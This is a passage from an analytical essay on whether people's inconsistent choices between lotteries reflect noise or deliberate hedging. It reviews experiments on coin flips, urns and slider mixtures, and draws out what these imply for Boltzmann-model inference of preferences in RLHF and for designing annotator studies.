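In the same data, subjects' repeated choices were inconsistent in 716 cases, and 51% of these were followed by a mixed urn for the same pair, compared with 19% of the consistent cases. So inconsistency and open mixing go together, partly because both are common on HARD pairs. But in about half of the inconsistent cases, the subject turned down every mixture when offered one. If urn choices reflect what people want, deliberate mixing can account for at most about half of the inconsistency in this experiment. This is only a rough limit because the urn choices are also noisy.

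Feldman and Rehbeck compared their budget task with consecutive repetitions of the same choice, which should be more favorable to deliberate randomization. The correlations between the two tasks were 0.33 and 0.42 for two pairs of lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva call this high consistency. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the correlation comes mostly from people who chose one pure option in both tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether people who mix do so in similar proportions in both.

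### Paying for a coin flip

A person who values a mixture should be willing to pay for it. In their third experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 221 online participants the seven pairs from the announced part of the 2017 study. Each pair appeared four times as an ordinary choice and four times with the option of a coin flip. The flip was either free or cost 10, 30 or 50 pence.

Participants chose inconsistently in 32% of the ordinary cases, but they rarely used the coin. They used it 11.9% of the time when it was free and 5.9% of the time when it cost 10 pence. Across the three positive prices, they used it 4.5% of the time on average.

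The 4.5% is a share of offers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 29% from 2017, which is a share of people. Of the 221 online participants, 56 (25%) paid for a coin flip at least once, although they had 21 opportunities and the 2017 subjects had ten. The new experiment therefore confirms that a minority of people will pay for a coin flip, and it also shows that they seldom do so.

Some of these online flips also probably reflect carelessness rather than a taste for mixtures. Including the free flips, participants flipped the coin 7.0% of the time on HARD pairs and 5.2% of the time on the dominated pair, where a flip makes no sense. The gap was much wider in 2017.

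Their second experiment, with 225 other online participants, tested whether making two options closer in value causes people to randomize openly more often. Halving all the prizes in a pair, which brings the options closer together, raised the use of a free coin flip from 4.7% to 5.5% of choices. The effect is in the predicted direction but tiny.

Participants' written answers at the end of the third experiment are more informative. About 90% had noticed that some questions repeated, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 said they had changed their minds and only 10 mentioned hedging or something like it. In the 2017 questionnaire, which covered announced repetitions, 79% of those who had varied their choices gave a deliberate reason. People may be reluctant to admit that they weren't trying to be consistent, so the number of hedgers could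 be higher. Still, the contrast suggests that many more people mix on purpose when repetitions are announced than when they are not.

### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney tested whether people still want a mixture after making it. In the basic version of the experiment, online participants used a slider to mix two lotteries in steps of 10%. Later, they used a slider again to choose between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made.

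Suppose someone makes a mixture of 70% p and 30% q, and then has to divide the weight between that mixture and p. If they made the mixture because they liked it better than anything else available, they should put all the weight on it, though Adeney also accepts 90%. If the 70% instead reflects a noisy preference for p over q, they should also prefer p to the mixture, which is partly q, so p should get at least half of the weight.

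About half of the original answers put everything on one lottery and so made no mixture to test. Among the rest, 14.8% of cases fit a strict liking for mixtures and 75.7% fit noisy preference. (Some fit both.)

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because many more answers count as noise. The nine possible mixtures in the first part and eleven slider positions in the second make 99 combinations, of which 18 fit a strict liking for mixtures and 59 fit noisy preference. Someone who moved the slider at random would support noisy preference 60% of the time. Adeney corrects for this by comparing the real results with simulated random answers. A second simulation keeps people's actual mixtures and randomizes only the later answers, which raises the benchmark for noisy preference to about 68%.

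| Version | Fit strict liking | Random benchmark | Fit noisy preference | Random benchmark, real mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 18.2% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Slider, told that mixtures would return | 23.7% | 18.2% | 75.7% | 67.9% |
| Ten separate answers on one screen | 11.4% | 18.2% | 78.4% | 68.1% |

After the correction, noisy preference still does better than chance, but only by 7 to 10 percentage points, far less than the raw figures suggest. A strict liking for mixtures does worse than chance in two versions. It does better in the version where participants knew that their own mixtures would reappear, so some people in the basic version may not have recognized theirs.

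The corrected comparison still favors noisy preference in one way. An even mixture doesn't show which lottery the person prefers, so Adeney counts any later answer as consistent with noise. Even mixtures made up 31% of the tested cases in the basic version. Without them, 65% of the remaining cases fit noisy preference, compared with 55% expected by chance.

The test can also count people as noisy when they like mixtures but choose them slightly imprecisely. The cautious person from the earlier example wants about 62.5% p. If they set the slider to 50%, they will later want to correct the mixture by adding 20% of p. A dislike of complexity could have a similar effect. The screen showed each mixture as a single lottery with all its possible prizes, and Adeney found that people gave less weight to lotteries with more prizes. Participants may have liked dividing their chances between two simple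 lotteries but disliked the long list of prizes this produced.

Noise is an odd explanation for a slider set to 70%. Noisy preference predicts that someone will choose p on 70% of occasions, not that they will ask for a 70% chance of p on one occasion. Someone who prefers p should move the slider all the way to p. The results are good evidence that most people don't think the mixtures they make are better than both of the lotteries in them. The results don't explain why people make these mixtures. People may be using the slider to express how strongly they prefer one lottery, even though it sets their chance of getting that lottery.

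## What the evidence implies for Boltzmann inference

An analyst who uses a Boltzmann model infers differences in utility from how often people give each answer. This works if answers vary only because of errors of the kind the model assumes. If some people are hedging, or if some tiny differences in utility produce no errors, the analyst will infer the wrong utilities, and collecting more data won't help.

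### Hedging looks like a preference

The cautious person from the first example chooses p 62.5% of the time and q the rest of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, this implies that p is worth more than q by ln(0.625/0.375)/β, or 0.51/β. In fact p and q are worth the same to this person, 37.5 each, and the mixture is worth 42.2. An analyst who acted on the inference and always supplied p would leave the person worse off.

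The analyst can even rank the lotteries in the wrong order. Suppose the top prize in q rises from 100 to 130. Lottery q is then worth 60 under v1 and 40 under v2. The cautious person goes by the lower figure, 40, and so prefers q to p. But a mixture with share λ of p is worth 60 − 22.5λ under v1 and 40 + 5λ under v2, and the lower of the two is highest at λ = 0.727. So the person now chooses p 73% of the time, up from 62.5%. They were using q as protection in case v1 was the right way to value money, and they need less of it now that it pays more. The analyst infers that p is better than q by 0.98/β, when the person actually values p less.

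These examples show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. In the urn experiment, deliberate mixing could explain at most about half of the inconsistency, and much of the mixing people do openly isn't this kind of hedging.

### Dominated options

The next problem arises whatever the cause of the variation, and it is visible in the 2017 data. Assume for simplicity that all subjects are identical and risk-neutral, and that their choices are independent. If they pick the better lottery with probability P each time, the chance that three answers are not all the same is

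1 − P³ − (1 − P)³ = 3P(1 − P).

On HARD2, 45% of subjects varied their answers across distant repetitions, which gives P = 0.816 and log odds of 1.49. The lotteries differ by 5.5 tokens in expected value, so β is about 0.27 per token. The table compares the model's predictions for other pairs at this β with what Agranov and Ortoleva observed.

| Pair | Gap in expected value (tokens) | Predicted to vary | Observed |
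|---|---|---|---|
| HARD2 | 5.5 | 45% (fitted) | 45% |
| HARD1 | 7.25 | 32% | 39% |
| HARD3 | 7.25 | 32% | 48% |
| HARD4 | 0 | 75% | 51% |
| EASY1 | 15 | 5% | 3% |
| FOSD1 | 5 | 49% | 0% |
| FOSD2 | 0.5 | 75% | 6% |

The model does well on EASY1 and passably on the HARD pairs. On FOSD1, a choice between a sure 98 and a sure 103, it predicts that about 39 of the 80 subjects would vary their answers, but none did.

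A higher β doesn't solve the problem. To lower the rate on FOSD2 to 6%, β would have to be about 7.7 per token, almost thirty times the fitted value. With a β that high, 45% of people would vary on a HARD pair only if its lotteries were within about 0.2 tokens, or one cent, of each other in value. It is hard to believe that so many subjects were that close to indifference on all four HARD pairs, although some may well have been on one, since subjects differ in their attitudes to risk.

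The same mismatch distorts inference. An analyst who used the fitted β and saw only the 6% rate on FOSD2 would conclude that the better lottery was worth 14 tokens more, when the real gap is half a token. People are consistent when a comparison is easy, even if very little is at stake. The Boltzmann model attributes all of that consistency to strength of preference, so it exaggerates small but obvious advantages.

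Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concede this problem and also found it in their own data: only 4 of the 103 subjects in their first experiment were inconsistent on FOSD1. They respond with a random-parameter model, in which the noise affects a person's attitude to risk. This keeps the idea that variation is noise but gives up the Boltzmann formula. It also requires the analyst to know which parameter fluctuates, which is fairly clear for gambles but much less clear for a choice between two essays.

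### Adding an option

The Boltzmann model satisfies Regularity, which means that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove by construction that deliberate mixing must violate Regularity in at least one case.

Suppose a person likes to mix two lotteries, p and q, and their best mixture is m. Let m′ be a single lottery that is very slightly worse than m, for instance because one of its prizes is a little smaller. When offered only p and m′, the person almost always chooses m′, because it is nearly as good as m and adding any substantial amount of p would move them away from the best mixture. If q is then added to the menu, the person can make m by mixing p and q, so they stop choosing m′, and the frequency of p rises from almost zero to its full share in m.

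In the running example, m′ could be the best mixture with its prize of 50 cut to 49. The cautious person values m′ at 41.6 and p at 37.5, and never chooses p when only those two are available. When q is also available, they choose p 62.5% of the time.

Human feedback often consists of choices between only two options, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that deliberate mixing must violate a condition that analysts can check with pairs alone. If a person picks a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, the condition requires them to pick a over c at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The Boltzmann model always satisfies this condition, but the cautious person violates it. With the improved q, they always choose q over a sure 39 and a sure 39 over p, so the condition requires them to always choose q over p. Instead, they choose p over q 73%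 of the time.

A violation of either rule wouldn't prove that someone was hedging, though. Many experiments have found that people sometimes choose an option more often when a similar but clearly worse one is added. Deliberate mixing can't explain this, because a dominated option never improves a mixture.

### In defense of the formula

The Boltzmann model correctly predicts one major pattern, that people choose less consistently when their options are closer in utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found this in their first experiment, where they estimated each subject's utility function from 20 pairs of lotteries and used it to predict inconsistency on 37 other pairs. Unlike the 2017 regressions, this result doesn't depend on comparing very hard questions with very easy ones. For ordinary choices without dominated options, consistency is therefore a reasonable rough guide to strength of preference.

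The formula also fits one kind of deliberate randomization, the model by Fudenberg and colleagues that rewards people for spreading their choices around. In the Boltzmann case, the person chooses the probabilities P(x) to maximize

Σ P(x)u(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln P(x).

The second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the choices divided by β. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. At the best probabilities, shifting a little probability from one option to another cannot raise the total. So the marginal value of probability,

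u(x) − (ln P(x) + 1)/β,

must equal the same number k for every option. Rearranging gives ln P(x) = βu(x) − βk − 1, which means that P(x) is exp(βu(x)) times a constant. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the constant is 1/Σ exp(βu(c)), and the result is the Boltzmann formula.

An analyst who mistook this person's variation for error would still infer the right utilities but would draw the wrong advice from them. If someone picks x over y 75% of the time, the inferred utility gap is 1.1/β. If their choices of y are errors, always giving them x raises their average utility by a quarter of that gap, or 0.27/β. If they vary their choices because of the entropy bonus, always giving them x makes them worse off by ln(4/3)/β, or 0.29/β. The choices are identical in both cases, so one can't tell which case applies from how well the formula fits.

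This defense doesn't answer the earlier problems. The entropy bonus depends only on the probabilities of choosing each option, not on the prizes, so a person who wanted it would also sometimes choose dominated options and would have no special reason to combine lotteries with different weaknesses.

### Reward learning with the wrong choice model

Researchers who study reward learning have known for some time that a wrong model of human choice can lead to wrong inferences about what people want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, and had a program infer what these people wanted from what they did. When the program assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than its starting guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because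 they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The program infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

The program often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Biased behavior could also reveal more than perfectly rational behavior, provided the program modeled the bias correctly. The study did not simulate a liking for mixtures, so it supports the general worry about wrong models but does not measure how much harm this particular mistake does.

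More recent theory shows how much the inference relies on noise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches someone still learning what to do. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks toward zero, the observer can work out which action is best but not how much better it is. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann choice with a known β, the observer can also recover the sizes of the rewards. The observer can measure strength of preference only because the learner keeps making errors at rates that depend on it. If people vary their answers for some other reason, this method gives no basis for inferring how strong their preferences are.

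Some current work keeps the Boltzmann model but lets β vary. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge estimate how likely it was that a cognitive bias had influenced each comparison. They gave suspect comparisons a lower β, which reduced their weight in training. They simulated labels for a large set of questions designed to trigger biases, and these labels favored the biased answer three times out of four. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with a varying β.

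The improvement is large, but the setting favored it. The labels were artificial, every question had a correct answer, and the judge could often recognize biased answers. The judge would have no sign that someone was hedging between two good answers, because each answer is reasonable on its own. The developers also wouldn't learn that the person wanted a mixture by giving those answers less weight.

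### Do annotators agree with themselves?

To find out whether any of this matters for human feedback, researchers would first need to ask annotators the same question more than once, which they seldom do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed to measure inconsistency in annotators' answers.

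*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small exception. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If every annotator picked their favorite with a fixed probability, that probability would be about 80%. Agreement was 73.9% when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The Boltzmann model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so not every disagreement was a reversal.

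Ghafouri and colleagues searched an existing dataset, PRISM, for accidental repetitions. They found 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Their classification has no category for people who vary their answers on purpose. Hedging seems unlikely to explain the three ratings of the reply to "Hello", but it might explain some of the other cases.

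They also found, in a second dataset, that less consistent annotators gave lower ratings of harm. Removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So inconsistency doesn't simply average out. (Part of the link may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.)

A brief literature search found no study that tests whether annotators vary their answers deliberately, though one may exist. For now, the case for deliberate randomization in human feedback rests on analogy with the lottery experiments.

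The analogy is weak in an important respect, because the annotators had no prizes to hedge. In those experiments, one randomly chosen answer determined what the subject won, so varied answers produced a mixture of prizes. The annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned an hourly wage whichever response they preferred. An annotator could still split their votes because they want a chatbot to give short answers on some occasions and long ones on others. But they would have to think of their votes as instructions about the chatbot's overall behavior, and nobody seems to have checked whether annotators do.

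When each person labels a comparison once, a 75% majority means that three in four people chose that response, but it doesn't show how often any one of them would choose it again. The gap in reward that developers fit to such data reflects both disagreement between people and inconsistency within them. Evidence about why individuals contradict themselves bears only on the inconsistency.

### What a designer could do

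The simplest step is to repeat some questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose giving annotators the same pair twice and using how often their answers match to monitor quality and set bonuses. In their model, an annotator either considers a comparison carefully or picks at random, and more disagreement suggests less care. This is a sensible way to catch people who click without reading, but a bonus for consistency would also penalize anyone who varied their answers for a reason, and would give the others a reason to repeat their earlier answers from memory.

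Repeating comparisons would be more informative if designers followed the structure of the 2017 experiment. They could repeat some comparisons days apart without warning and others in a row with an announcement, then ask annotators who changed their answers why. If answers varied only when the repetitions were days apart, error or changing tastes would be the likelier cause. If they also varied when the repetitions came in a row, the explanations could help designers judge whether annotators wanted both kinds of response or were only reacting to the announcement.

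Designers could also let people give graded answers directly. In *Measuring decision confidence*, Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024) had subjects choose between a lottery and various sure amounts. In one task, subjects used a slider to set the probability of receiving the lottery, and in others they stated how confident they were in choosing it. The median correlations between the two measures were between 0.86 and 0.89. Some correlation was inevitable, because both measures should move from one end of the scale to the other as the sure amount rises from 0 to 10 euros. More tellingly, a more complicated lottery lowered people's confidence and moved their sliders toward 50%, while experience with the lottery did the opposite.

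A mixing weight can serve as a measure of confidence, and a single graded answer may replace several repetitions of a question. A developer could treat a weight of 70% on a response as a 70% chance of preferring it, which implies a reward gap of about 0.85/β. But this is right only if the person means that they are 70% sure. If they mean that they want that kind of response 70% of the time, the developer should aim for that mixture instead. The weight alone doesn't show which they mean, so the designer should ask separately how sure people are and whether they would rather always get one kind of response or a mix of both.
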